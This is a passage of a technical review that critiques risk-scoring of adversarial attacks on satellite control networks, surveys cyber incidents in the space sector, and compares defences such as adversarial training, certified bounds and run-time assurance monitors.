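L = 1 − (1 − Ldigital) × (1 − Lphysical)

The final score is

S = 10 × L × I

with a maximum of 10, where I is the impact. If the impact of the invented attack is 0.8, its score is 6.0.

The published formula for impact appears to contain a mistake. It multiplies (1 − s) for each kind of damage the attack does, where s is the severity of that damage, so the score falls as the damage becomes more severe. Shapira and colleagues write that the score should rise, so they probably meant to subtract the product from 1. With the formula as printed, an attack with a severity of 0.8 would have an impact of 0.2, and the invented attack would score only 1.5. Their software probably used the intended formula, because in their most fully analysed example, the attacks that the system's owners considered most damaging also ranked highest.

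The last rules set some scores to zero. For instance, every white-box attack scores zero if the attacker neither knows the model completely nor has full access to its workings.

### What a FRAME score can compare

The rescaling step compares each attack only with other attacks on the same system, so the easiest attack always gets a feasibility of 1, even if every attack on that system is extremely difficult. FRAME can therefore help an owner decide which attack on a given model to deal with first. It is much less suited to deciding which of two models is at greater risk, and giving priority to onboard control models requires that comparison.

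The success rates are also a poor match for controllers. Computer vision accounts for 56 per cent of the publications in the original dataset and cybersecurity for 21 per cent. None of the search terms mentions reinforcement learning, robotics or control, although the questionnaire offers reinforcement learning as a type of task. For an attitude controller, FRAME would probably have to rely on loose matches, many of them from image classifiers. Success against a classifier usually means a wrong label, which is not comparable with a wrong torque that the next command can correct. Shapira and colleagues also checked 50 of the automatically extracted records by hand and gave them an average accuracy of 0.8, so some of the success rates may be wrong.

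FRAME was tested on six real systems, including one for satellite beam hopping. The systems' owners agreed with its rankings, and three experts gave them an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. However, the owners and experts judged rankings that FRAME had already produced. Asking them for their own rankings first and then comparing the two would have been a harder test. Nobody carried out the attacks to see whether the high-scoring ones worked.

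The experts suggested adding a question about how many queries an attack needs, since monitoring may catch an attacker who makes many. This matters for satellites because in the "interactive" attacks that lead their ranking, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and watches how it responds. That is feasible against a website that scores product reviews, which was one of the six systems, but much less so against an attitude controller, whose inputs and torque commands an outsider can rarely see.

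Shapira and colleagues also show how to re-score a system after its owner retrains the model on examples of attacks. They multiply the old score by the attacks' success rate after retraining, which in their example reduces a score of 5.984 to 1.795. The old score already includes a success rate, so this method counts attack success twice and makes the defence look more effective than it is.

### The satellite version

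Shigol and colleagues added research on satellites and space systems to FRAME's dataset and extended its questionnaire to cover where the model runs and the satellite's orbit and ownership. Each answer has a weight, and a higher weight means attacks are more feasible.

| Attribute | Weights | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Segment | User 1.0, ground 0.7, payload 0.4, bus 0.1 | User equipment has exposed interfaces; the bus is tightly integrated |
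| Orbit | Low 1.0, medium 0.8, geostationary 0.7 | Low-orbit satellites use off-the-shelf parts and have short lives |
| Owner | Private or research 0.8, commercial 0.5, government 0.2 | Private and research operators have small budgets and little oversight |

They describe these weights as heuristic indicators for comparison, not measured probabilities, and recommend that future work calibrate them through surveys of experts.

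They then scored five applications, each taken from a published study. Case A is a group of DRL agents that choose radio channels on low-orbit satellites to avoid jamming. Case B controls the antenna beams of a geostationary satellite, and case C uses a deep Q-network to decide which areas the beams should serve. All three would send commands to the satellite's equipment, so they are onboard control models. Case D looks for interference in satellite signals at a network operations centre on the ground. Case E looks for faults in temperatures, voltages and other telemetry.

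The assessment lists six types of attacker, from activists to states, but does not state which type the team assumed when scoring each case. This omission is significant because FRAME's questions about access and knowledge have different answers for an insider and for someone with a radio transmitter. The assessment also does not identify who answered the questionnaire. In the original tests of FRAME, developers and researchers who worked closely with each system answered it, but most of the satellite applications exist only as designs or simulations.

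Shigol and colleagues report average scores for the five highest-ranked attacks in each case. A targeted model-poisoning attack averaged 8.42 and appeared in four of the five cases. The leading evasion attack averaged 7.99 and appeared in two. Both are black-box attacks in which the attacker sees only the model's decisions. From these results, they conclude that attacks on integrity are the main danger, that the importance of attacks on availability depends on the application, and that attacks on privacy are secondary.

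The paper breaks the scores down by the attacker's objective and by type of attack, but gives no overall average for each case. Each case has five attacks, so readers can calculate the averages in the table's last column from the two breakdowns.

| Case | Model's job | Range of published averages | Average of top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Choosing channels under jamming | 6.45 to 7.34 | 6.8 |
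| B | Controlling beams, geostationary | 8.64 to 9.35 | 8.9 |
| C | Allocating beams and frequencies | 8.93 | 8.9 |
| D | Detecting interference from the ground | 7.40 to 8.65 | 8.4 |
| E | Detecting faults in telemetry | 6.26 to 7.23 | 6.7 |

### Where the scores fail to support the ranking

The assessment's abstract describes anti-jamming control and telemetry-based fault detection as especially vulnerable, yet these cases (A and E) have the two lowest average scores, about two points below the beam-control cases. The abstract may reflect the team's judgement of the consequences rather than the scores, but the team does not explain the discrepancy.

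Control models do not all score high either. Two of the three are at the top of the table, but the third, the anti-jamming model, scores well below the interference detector, which runs on the ground and gives no commands to a satellite.

No case involves attitude control, although Shigol and colleagues list attitude stabilisation among the uses of machine learning in satellites. The bus, which contains the attitude control system, has the lowest feasibility weight. If the weights simply multiplied the risk, an attack on a bus controller would have to do seven times as much damage as an attack on a ground model to count as equally risky. That is conceivable if the attack on the ground model only mislabels a signal, while the attack on the controller could lose the satellite. But nobody has calculated such a score, so for attitude control no score supports the statement that "onboard control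 models exposed to adversarial inference" are high-risk. The paper's methods section gives them as an example of a combination that the team prioritised.

Shigol and colleagues do not say where the weights enter FRAME's formula, so their effect on the published scores is unclear. The weights cannot simply have multiplied the final score, because the payload weight of 0.4 would then have limited beam control to a score of 4. If the weights multiplied F by the same amount for every attack on a system, the rescaling would have cancelled them almost completely, because a weight w would add log w to log F, log Fmin and log Fmax, and the subtractions would remove it.

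To test the weights, the team repeated the scoring with a larger gap between low and geostationary orbit (1.0 and 0.4) and with a smaller one (1.0 and 0.9). The scores changed, but integrity attacks still ranked highest. This is weak support for the weights, because all attacks on a given satellite share its orbit, so changing the orbit weight will rarely change their order. The team reports no test of the segment weights, which differ by a factor of ten and matter most when comparing onboard and ground models.

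The segment weights also treat breaking into a segment and influencing its inputs as the same kind of access. A bus is hard to break into, but an attacker can affect a model that measures radio signals without breaking in. Shigol and colleagues associate anti-jamming mainly with the satellite's command and telemetry radio, which is part of the bus. They don't state which weight they gave case A, but if it was the bus weight, they treated one of the most reachable inputs on the satellite as one of the least reachable, which might help explain the low score.

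Several other details of the assessment are inconsistent:

- The text describes case C as running on the satellite, but the label in the figure describes it as ground-based. Moving a model from the payload to the ground raises its weight from 0.4 to 0.7.
- The text reports evasion and model poisoning in all five cases. The figure has only one type of attack for case C.
- A summary table lists attacks on integrity, availability and privacy for case D, while the figure has scores for only two of those objectives.
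- An earlier matrix rates adversarial attacks as having low or no relevance to beam hopping. Evasion attacks on the beam-control model in case B later average 8.87.

#### Poisoning and evasion

The averages of 8.42 for poisoning and 7.99 for evasion come from different sets of cases, so the gap may reflect differences between the cases more than between the attacks. An attack's score also counts towards its average only in cases where the attack ranks in the top five. An attack that scored above 8 on a beam-control model could miss that model's list, while latency attacks on the anti-jamming model made the list with an average of 6.45. A fair comparison would average each attack over all five cases, whatever its rank.

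The name of the top-ranked attack is also misleading. Shigol and colleagues describe model poisoning as tampering with training or retraining. In FRAME, tampering with training data is a separate attack called data poisoning, and model poisoning means changing the model's parameters directly, for instance through a malicious update. Anyone who can do that to a satellite can replace the whole controller, so they don't need a more sophisticated attack.

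Model poisoning may rank first partly because FRAME multiplies the scores of an attack's conditions. Its mapping lists five conditions for this attack and at least seven for each targeted data-poisoning attack. Every score below 1 lowers the product, so an attack with fewer conditions tends to score higher. But one of the five is the ability to change the model's parameters, which may be as hard as several of the other conditions put together. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the experts divided each attack into conditions.

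The highest score in the assessment is therefore a reason to protect the model file, but it does not show that false sensor readings are a serious danger. The phrase "exposed to adversarial inference" most naturally refers to false readings, and the evidence for their danger is the evasion score, which has all the weaknesses described above.

FRAME lists the five highest-scoring attacks on every system, however hard they are, so the frequency of poisoning and evasion in those lists cannot support the team's conclusion that these attacks are feasible. The scores can also vary considerably. In their earlier work, Shapira and colleagues scored a different beam-hopping system, and its three leading attacks received 7.389, 6.41 and 6.35, about as far below the scores in cases B and C as those in the anti-jamming case.

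### Reasons for priority that the scores leave out

FRAME's 33 questions leave out four factors that matter for a satellite: how quickly a wrong output takes effect, how long the owner would take to notice, whether anyone could repair the damage, and how many copies of the model are in use.

A controller's output takes effect immediately, so a wrong torque turns the satellite before anyone has seen the error. In the earlier example, 15 seconds of wrong full torque left a small satellite rotating at about 40 degrees per second. If an attacker instead fools the fault detector in case E, an operator may miss a warning, but other people and programs can still notice the fault.

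Operators are also out of contact much of the time. At InnoCube's altitude, one orbit takes about 95 minutes, and a pass over a ground station lasts 12 minutes at most. On many orbits the satellite does not pass over the station. With a single station, operators may therefore learn of a problem hours after it began. This argument is weaker for large constellations with many ground stations or links between satellites, and for geostationary satellites, which stay in view permanently.

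The third concern is that a vulnerable controller can be hard to repair after launch. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Why Space Infrastructure's Biggest Cyber Risk Never Leaves the Ground*, a satellite's hardware is essentially fixed at launch, often for ten years or more. If a controller is vulnerable because it has no second source of attitude data, operators can't add a star tracker later. The neural network is easier to change, as LeLaR's retraining after launch showed. But uploading a new one requires a working radio link and enough power, and a tumbling satellite may have neither.

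Finally, one model may fly on many satellites. An attacker who finds damaging inputs for one network can try them on every satellite that carries the same weights, without having to hope that they also work on a different network. In Computer Weekly's *As space gets crowded, cyber threats from jamming to stalker satellites loom*, Patrick Trinkler similarly warns that an operator who uses one encryption key throughout a fleet and loses it has lost every satellite. His reasoning is sound, though his company sells key-management software. Shared hardware already creates this problem. CYSAT, a space cybersecurity conference series, has reported that a flaw in one type of satellite radio put 28 missions at risk.

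A stolen key works on every satellite that uses it, but a false reading must also arrive at the right moment and fit each satellite's motion. An attacker on the ground would therefore have to repeat most physical attacks for each satellite. The attacker could avoid this repetition if the manufacturer installed a compromised component throughout a fleet. No fleet is yet known to fly a learned attitude controller, so for now this is a concern about future designs.

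### Reasons against, and the replies

#### Simpler attacks

Thummala and colleagues point out that an attacker who can command the satellite has little reason to fool its controller. That attacker could switch the controller off, use up the propellant or point the satellite away from the Sun. Such access is hard to get but not impossible. Antoine Hautin, vice-president of a French cybersecurity association, says in Journal du Net's *Cybersécurité* (2026) that a remote takeover of a satellite is unlikely today. But he says the weaknesses his group has found could let attackers compromise the ground part of the command chain.

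The main reply is that attacks through signals and sensors need no command access. This reply is strong for an anti-jamming model, because its input includes whatever an attacker transmits. It is weaker, but still relevant, for a camera that guides a spacecraft towards another object, because the attacker may be able to change what the camera captures. It is weak for a controller like LeLaR's, whose sensors are enclosed in the satellite's body.

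An attacker who controls a single component has more access than an outsider but less than someone with full command access. McAmis and colleagues simulated such a case, in which false readings from a compromised star tracker misled a conventional controller. Their result is a reason to distrust components, but it would justify giving learned controllers special priority only if the same false readings affected them more.

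Some components offer attackers an even more direct route. CYSAT has also reported that the check on new firmware for one commercial reaction wheel did not use a true digital signature, which would prove who issued the software. If an attacker could install altered firmware on a wheel, choosing a different controller would give little protection.

A second reply is that an attacker with command access might still prefer to deceive the controller, because the result would look like a malfunction. Malicious commands may appear in the operator's logs, whereas the false readings in Vanlyssel and colleagues' simulation left no trace there. This could appeal to an attacker who wants to damage a satellite without starting an international crisis. The argument is plausible for states, but it assumes that investigators would not find the malicious software afterwards, and no known case supports it.

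#### Few targets

Few satellites have flown a learned controller, so ordinary security weaknesses affect far more of the space industry today. Journal du Net reports that an assessment of 170 French space companies gave them an average cybersecurity rating of 705 out of 1,000, slightly below the 725 for companies in all sectors. Web servers accounted for 81.8 per cent of the potentially critical weaknesses. A company with a limited security budget should generally fix its web servers before it works on protecting a learned controller from false gyroscope readings.

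But Shigol and colleagues gave control models priority for further study, which is a much weaker claim than saying operators should spend money on them first. Research is most useful before designs are fixed, so the small number of flights is partly a reason to do it now. That reason would be stronger if anyone could estimate how quickly learned controllers will spread. Many missions may never need one because a conventional controller is good enough.

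#### What attackers have done so far

Most publicly recorded attacks on the space sector have targeted organisations, ground equipment and radio links. Poirier (2026), in *Space Sector Faced More Than One Cyberattack Per Day in 2025*, counted 407 cyber operations against the sector in 2025. None of them affected a satellite in orbit, according to Maldonado (2026), in *407 ciberataques al sector espacial, ninguno contra un satélite*.

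Wars account for many of the recorded operations. A study from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, found 237 operations against space organisations after the Israel-Hamas war began in October 2023, according to The Jerusalem Post. A third of them took place during the 12-day war between Israel and Iran in 2025. Via Satellite's *The Space Sector Under Cyber Fire in the US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reports that analysts identified at least 25 operations in the first two months of the war that began on 28 February 2026, and describes that number as a likely undercount.

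Criminals look for data and ransoms. Space ISAC, the industry's information-sharing centre, counted about 25 space organisations that ransomware groups targeted in 2024, according to Mayer Brown's *Securing the Final Frontier* (2025). The World Economic Forum's *Securing space tech* (2025) reports that Poland's space agency disconnected its network from the internet after attackers broke into it in March 2025.

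The best-known attack on a satellite service followed the same pattern. Just before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers disabled thousands of modems on Viasat's KA-SAT network. Mayer Brown notes that Viasat and several governments attributed the attack to Russia. The attackers got in through a badly configured virtual private network, and according to Infosecurity Magazine they did not access the spacecraft. The attack had large military and civilian effects and required no knowledge of attitude control or neural networks.

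These figures are good evidence about what attackers find easy and worthwhile, but much poorer evidence about attacks on learned controllers. So few of these controllers are in orbit that we would expect no recorded attacks even if they were very vulnerable. Many incidents also never become public. Poirier searched Telegram channels, criminals' forums and other open sources, which favours attackers who seek publicity or customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that operators often record incidents as anomalies, that contractors handle them discreetly and that governments classify military cases.

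Some evidence also supports giving priority to certain control models. Several militaries and governments use jamming, and Trinkler cites the jamming of Starlink terminals in Iran. An anti-jamming model would face people who already have transmitters and a reason to use them, so the attacker's access is the most realistic part of the scenario. It is unknown whether the attacker could do more harm by exploiting the model than by jamming every channel within reach.

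The break-ins on the ground matter for attitude controllers because an attacker who reaches the computers used to train a controller's neural network could alter it before launch or before an update. Kratos' *Threat Briefing Year in Review 2026 Space Threat Assessment* lists company networks, cloud services and suppliers among the space sector's main weak points today. This is consistent with FRAME's high score for model poisoning, despite the faults in how FRAME produced it.

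### Which controllers to study first

The arguments support prioritising control models separately, according to who can reach their inputs. Research on evasion should start with radio controllers, because an attacker needs no access to the satellite and already has a motive. Models that steer by camera should come next. Getting the right light or pattern in front of the lens is difficult, but an error during a close approach could cause a collision.

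Evasion attacks by outsiders deserve less priority for attitude controllers that use only enclosed sensors. A compromised component and a tampered model file are more pressing risks for these controllers. Evasion would deserve more priority in a design that relied on sun sensors, star trackers or position data from navigation satellites, because an attacker might influence those inputs from outside.

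Testing these judgements would be cheap compared with a space mission. Enough of LeLaR's design is public for a researcher to build a similar network and run the fair comparison described earlier, in which the network and InnoCube's conventional controller each receive the worst readings a real sensor could produce. If those readings degraded the network's control no more than the conventional controller's, there would be little reason to give learned attitude control special priority. If they degraded it much more, designers could still change the inputs or add a second sensor before launch.

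## Training and checking the network so that small changes matter less

Before launch, developers can reduce the harm specific to a neural network by changing how they train it or what it reads and commands. They can also calculate limits on how far a false reading can move its commands. Changes to training usually add no computing load on board, because they alter a network's weights but not its size. Shigol and colleagues recommend training satellite models on the kind of altered inputs that attackers use, but they did not test this. Most of the measured gains come from simulated robots and cars.

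### Training against an adversary

The random variation in LeLaR's simulator prepared the network for the average case. Training of that kind looks for

max over π of E[R(π, d)]

where d is a disturbance that the simulator draws at random, R is the total reward, and E is the average over many draws. Adversarial training looks for

max over π of min over d in D of R(π, d)

where D is the set of disturbances that an adversary may use. The inner minimum is an attack, and the outer maximum is ordinary training on the results of that attack. Mądry and colleagues used this min-max form to harden image classifiers. Pinto and colleagues applied it to reinforcement learning in 2017 by training a second agent to produce the disturbances.

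Training with random errors can include a harmful case and still teach the network almost nothing about it. If each of 39 inputs has an independent error that is equally likely to push the torque up or down, all 39 push it up about once in 550 billion draws. LeLaR's second round of training had a billion steps. In that many draws, at least 37 of the errors would push the torque up about once. A single step in a billion has almost no weight in an average, but an adversary produces such cases all the time.

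Leiva-Vélez and colleagues applied the method to a simulated Moon landing in a preliminary study of October 2026. Their lander is a point mass whose network sets the direction and strength of the thrust. Training had three stages:

1. The network learned to land without disturbances, from varied starting points.
2. It trained further under random disturbances of increasing strength.
3. A second network learned to disturb the lander, and the two took turns at training.

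The adversary could push the lander, tilt its thrust and make its engine less efficient. It had to stay within the same limits as the random disturbances, and it could change each disturbance only gradually. Its only reward was the lander's final distance from the pad.

Within those limits, the adversary found sequences that made the randomly trained network land much less precisely. After the third stage, the network performed better under strong disturbances but lost some precision in mild conditions. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues think it had partly specialised in countering its adversary, and they suggest mixing calm, random and adversarial conditions throughout training. They plot their results without giving success rates, so the size of the gain is hard to judge.

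The study is also weak evidence about false sensor readings because the adversary changed the forces on the lander, not what its sensors reported. In addition, the network received the current disturbances among its inputs and could respond to them directly, using information a satellite under attack would not have.

### Training against wrong commands

An alternative is to train the network to cope with errors in its own commands. In the method that Nie and colleagues developed, the training software learns a pessimistic estimate of each action's long-run value:

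Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Q(s′, a′ + δ)]

Here a′ is the action the policy would take in the next state s′, and δ is an error in that action. The estimate assumes that every later command will have the most harmful error within the budget. PGD approximates that error, so there is no second agent to train. The policy then maximises a weighted mix of this estimate and an ordinary one, with weights of 0.4 to 0.6 so that it does not become too cautious.

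The table shows average rewards for three simulated robots. In the strongest attack, the attacker chooses the command error with the lowest pessimistic value.

| Robot | Training | No attack | Random errors | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Standard PPO | 2,964 | 2,429 | −114 |
| Ant | With random errors | 2,760 | 2,387 | 58 |
| Ant | With worst-case errors | 3,135 | 2,588 | 523 |
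| Walker2d | Standard PPO | 4,324 | 4,283 | 1,319 |
| Walker2d | With random errors | 4,366 | 4,393 | 899 |
| Walker2d | With worst-case errors | 4,705 | 4,650 | 1,936 |
| Hopper | Standard PPO | 3,180 | 2,916 | 1,473 |
| Hopper | With random errors | 3,108 | 2,951 | 1,773 |
| Hopper | With worst-case errors | 3,413 | 3,379 | 2,575 |

Training with worst-case errors gave the best result in every column, including the one without an attack, so it did not reduce normal performance on these robots. Even with this training, the attack cut Walker2d's reward by 59 per cent. Random errors were an unreliable substitute, because Walker2d had a lower reward under the strongest attack when trained with them than with standard training.

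An older method, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor used in 2019, did much worse. It trained policies alongside an attacker that altered their commands. Nie and colleagues compared it with standard TD3, another common training algorithm. On the HalfCheetah robot, the older method scored 1,461 without an attack, while TD3 scored 9,745. Under the strongest attack, the older method scored 676 and TD3 scored 2,941. On Walker2d, the older method raised the reward under attack from 740 to 1,070 but lowered the reward without an attack by a third. The newer method scored higher than both on both robots, with and without an attack.

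Nobody has reported trying this on a satellite, but the budgets are large enough to be useful. Nie and colleagues trained with ε between 0.1 and 0.3. On LeLaR's scale, where full torque is 1, an ε of 0.2 is a fifth of full torque. A false attitude error of 1 degree moved the command of the invented network with an L of 20 by less than that, 17 per cent, so this kind of training could also protect against some false readings. The value estimates are needed only on the ground, so the satellite would carry a network of the same size as before.

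### Penalising steep responses

Developers can also train the network to respond less steeply. They add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

κ · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖π(o + δ) − π(o)‖²

The second factor is the largest squared change in the command that a false observation within the budget can cause, and κ sets its weight relative to the task. Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper uses this type of penalty, based on the paper's upper limit on lost reward.

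The penalty adds no computation on board, but it can make the controller sluggish. If it lowers a network's sensitivity to the attitude error from 20 to 2, roughly the PD controller's figure, the attitude change needed to switch the network from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other rises from about 11 degrees to about 120. The less sensitive network will usually have to start braking earlier and turn more slowly, unless it makes more use of the rotation rate. No satellite measurements show how much this would worsen pointing or how much harm it would prevent.

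LeLaR's second round of training penalized abrupt changes of torque by comparing each command with the previous one during normal operation. A smoothness penalty instead compares the commands that the network would give for a true and a false reading at the same moment. A controller can issue smooth commands in normal operation and still respond sharply to a reading that was not in its training.

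### Filtering the inputs and combining networks

Mohan and colleagues cleaned the network's inputs instead of changing the network. Their defence, which they call an ensemble, puts three filters in front of a single network, although the term usually means several networks that vote or average their outputs. One filter adds a little random noise to try to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal observations and tends to drop whatever doesn't fit them. The third, principal component analysis, keeps only the main patterns of variation found in normal data. The driving network receives the average of the three results.

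| Motorway driving | Average reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no filter | 30.63 | 0.03 |
| FGSM attack, no filter | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| FGSM attack, best single filter | 7.15 | 0.24 |
| FGSM attack, three filters averaged | 18.38 | 0.09 |

The best reward and the best collision rate in the third row come from different filters. In the easier task of merging into traffic, the three filters together brought the reward back to 11.49, close to the 11.93 without an attack.

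These gains probably overstate the protection. The attacker computed each change from the driving network alone and ignored the filters. An attacker who knew about them could also compute the gradient through the autoencoder and the principal component analysis, and average over the random noise. Mohan and colleagues tested only FGSM and list stronger attacks as future work. They also did not test the filters without an attack, so the filters' effect on normal performance is unknown.

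On a satellite, an autoencoder of the same design with LeLaR's 39 inputs would have about 26,000 weights, more than twice as many as the wheel network. If computing time grows in proportion, it would add about 90 milliseconds to each one-second cycle. The cycle has room for that, but a filter trained on normal observations is likely to pass a false reading that looks normal, such as a slow gyroscope drift.

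A true ensemble of five LeLaR networks would take about 190 milliseconds per cycle. Averaging their commands would help if different false readings fooled different networks. It would help much less if the same false reading fooled most of them, which is plausible for networks that learned the same task in the same simulator.

### Proving a limit on the response

A certified bound is a calculated range that contains every command the network can give for a stated range of observations, so it doesn't depend on finding the most harmful observation.

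A network with one input and two neurons shows how the calculation works. Suppose that the true input is 0.10 and an attacker can shift it by up to 0.02, so that o lies between 0.08 and 0.12. The network computes

h₁ = ReLU(3o − 0.2)
h₂ = ReLU(−2o + 0.3)
u = 0.5h₁ + 0.4h₂

where ReLU replaces a negative number with zero and leaves any other number unchanged, and u is the command.

Interval propagation, the simplest method, works out the range of each neuron separately. 3o − 0.2 runs from 0.04 to 0.16 and −2o + 0.3 runs from 0.06 to 0.14, so these are the ranges of h₁ and h₂. This gives a lowest possible command of 0.5 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.044 and a highest of 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.14 = 0.136.

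The true range of u is narrower, from 0.076 to 0.104. Neither neuron reaches zero in this interval, so the formulas combine into u = 0.7o + 0.02. The interval bound is safe because no input in the interval can produce a command outside it, but it is more than three times as wide as the true range. It is calculated as if h₁ and h₂ could be at their highest together, although h₁ is highest when o is 0.12 and h₂ when o is 0.08.

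Verification software can tighten such a bound in two ways. The first is to split the range of o. Treating 0.08 to 0.10 and 0.10 to 0.12 separately gives command ranges of 0.060 to 0.106 and 0.074 to 0.120, so the overall range shrinks to 0.060 to 0.120. The second is to carry each neuron's formula in terms of o through the network, which gives the exact answer here. If o could fall below about 0.067, h₁ would be zero for part of the range and its graph would bend. The software would then enclose the graph between two straight lines or split the range at the bend.

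If u were a fraction of full torque, the exact calculation would prove that no false reading in this range could move the command by more than 2.8 per cent of full torque. The proof holds only for observations near 0.10. Engineers would have to repeat it across all the observations a satellite might encounter, and the proof would still cover only one decision at a time.

### Proofs about whole manoeuvres

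A proof about a manoeuvre has to model the satellite's motion as well as the network. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) describes a tool called CLIPPER that links a copy of the network and the equations of motion for each time step into one calculation, then bounds the set of states the vehicle can reach. If the software passes only the range of each state variable to the next step, it loses information about which values occur together, as in the small example, and the error grows with each step. CLIPPER can carry the formulas across time steps to prevent this, and it splits the problem where the bounds are too loose.

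Akinwande and colleagues tested it on problems from a 2025 comparison of verification tools. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to produce a certificate, and a dash means the tool reached no conclusion.

| Problem | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | immrax | CROWN-Reach | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
| Spacecraft docking in two dimensions | 4 | 40 | – | – | – | – |
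| Navigation, ordinary training | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | – | – | 265.1 |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | – | – | 7.4 |

Three tools certified the attitude controller within seconds, so formal proof is feasible for small learned controllers of this kind. But the benchmark included no disturbances and gave the network the true state. A proof against spoofing would have to account for a range of false readings at every step. It would also have to be much longer for LeLaR, whose network takes 39 numbers as input and needed 114 decisions to settle in its first test.

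Robust training may also make a network faster to check. In the two navigation rows, CLIPPER took about an eighth as long on the network with robust training as on the one without it, and CORA took less than a thirtieth as long. When a network's output changes less steeply, the bounds stay tighter, so the software splits the problem less often.

Docking is a hard control problem, even though it has only four state variables. In *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024), researchers simulated 4,000 random approaches with each of several networks. Even small networks learned to dock reliably, but using larger ones was not enough to make docking reliably safe.

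*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (2024) reports that calculating the reachable states, which is what CLIPPER does, gave no guarantee for a docking spacecraft, but two other proof methods did. The first, k-induction, shows that if a property has held for k steps in a row, it must also hold at the next. Together with training designed to make verification easier, it guaranteed that the spacecraft would eventually dock. The second uses a Lyapunov barrier certificate, a function that assigns a number to every state. If the number falls at every step and every unsafe state has a higher number than the starting states, the spacecraft can never become unsafe. This method guaranteed both docking and safety.

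*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) also describes a proof that a docking network would dock from anywhere in a bounded region and never hit its target too fast. According to the paper, such methods are limited to systems with few observations and actions and fairly simple motion. None of these docking results proves that a network would remain safe if its sensor readings were false.

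### Restricting inputs and outputs

Some protection comes from the design of the controller and doesn't depend on how well training went.

The simplest step is to remove inputs that the task hardly needs, such as the ten magnetometer inputs of LeLaR's wheel network. By the weighted-sum estimate, removing ten of the 39 inputs would reduce the worst change in the command by about a quarter, assuming those ten have average weight. More importantly, a false magnetic field could no longer affect the wheels. The satellite can still use the magnetometer to check its other sensors.

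Engineers can also limit how fast an input may change. In the earlier example, full wheel torque changed the satellite's rotation rate by 2.7 degrees per second in one second. If the gyroscope reading for that axis jumps by 10 degrees per second between two steps, it is false and the software can reject it. The limit has to leave room for noise, and it doesn't stop a slow drift like the one in McAmis and colleagues' compromised star tracker.

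Limits on the output work against every kind of false reading because they apply to the command itself. If the torque may change by at most 20 per cent of its full value per second, a satellite at rest gains about 0.5 degrees per second from the first wrong command, instead of 2.7 without the limit. The limit also slows the response. Switching from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other takes ten seconds, and the satellite may overshoot unless the network was trained with the same limit. A cap on the torque itself causes less of this problem, and LeLaR still reached its target with one.

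The strongest restriction is to let the network add only a small correction to a conventional controller. If the correction is capped at 10 per cent of full torque and an attacker holds it at that limit, a conventional controller with InnoCube's PD gains would balance it at an attitude error of about 5.7 degrees, and the satellite would stay there instead of spinning up. The false readings might also mislead the conventional controller, but that harm is predictable.

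Fabisch and colleagues found that hybrids of this kind need not reduce performance. Within the range of conditions they had planned for, their hybrid re-entry controllers followed the commanded angle better than conventional ones. The hybrids also coped better with changes in the vehicle's mass and in how quickly its flaps moved.

A hybrid is also easier to analyse. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) added a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to a standard linear controller for docking. They calculated how much thrust errors could disturb the spacecraft's motion if each thruster was also up to 5 per cent too strong or too weak. Using their most precise method, they proved that the disturbance, added up over time, is at most 1.15 times the size of the thrust error in the units they used. A faster method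 that also works for very deep networks gave a limit of 1.23, and an older one that reduces the network to a single sensitivity figure gave 1.79 at best.

These figures are for wrong thrust, not false readings. If an engineer also has a limit on how far false readings can change the thrust, multiplying that limit by these figures gives a limit on the harm to the motion, with a small allowance for thruster errors.

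### Choosing the budget

The main objection to robust training and certified bounds is that they only cover errors up to a chosen ε, which an attacker can exceed. A network that withstands errors of 0.05 in each input may fail at 0.2. A separate limit on each input also describes spoofing poorly, because a real attack usually changes several inputs in a coordinated way over many steps. The choice of ε also affects results. Nie and colleagues tested their robots against command errors of 0.2 and got the best results from training with an ε between 0.20 and 0.25. Within that range, smaller values did better against weak attacks and larger ones against strong attacks.

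Engineers can derive the budget, meaning the largest change an attacker could make to a measurement, from the physics of each sensor. For a radio receiver, the attacker's likely transmitter power, antenna and distance determine how much received power can rise. For a sun sensor, the laser intensity that could reach the satellite determines how far the measured direction can move. The developers can then feed the false measurement into the estimation software, so that all the network's inputs that depend on it change together.

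This training works when physics limits the attacker to fairly small changes. Sometimes the calculation shows that the possible change is too large for training to counter. For example, if an attacker might control a magnetorquer close to the magnetometer, the designer should take the magnetometer out of the control loop.

Physics doesn't usefully limit how much a compromised component or malicious software can change a reading. In these cases, the budget depends on which readings pass the satellite's own checks, and even a very small budget may be too large, as the constant gyroscope error in the earlier example showed.

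## Monitors and fallback controllers that limit the damage

Training can't prepare a network for every false reading, but engineers can still limit what a wrong command does to the satellite. In run-time assurance, a simple trusted monitor checks the learned controller's commands. Before the satellite crosses a safety limit, the monitor corrects the command or hands control to a fallback controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that engineers then have to verify only the protective part, and don't have to repeat that work when they change the learned controller.

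The same arrangement already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system predicted the collision, levelled the wings and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The best-known design for software is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes its three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple controller that engineers can test exhaustively, and a decision module. Both controllers receive the sensor data and compute a command at every step. The decision module uses the complex controller's command until the system is about to leave its safe region, then switches to the simple controller's command.

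### When the monitor has to take over

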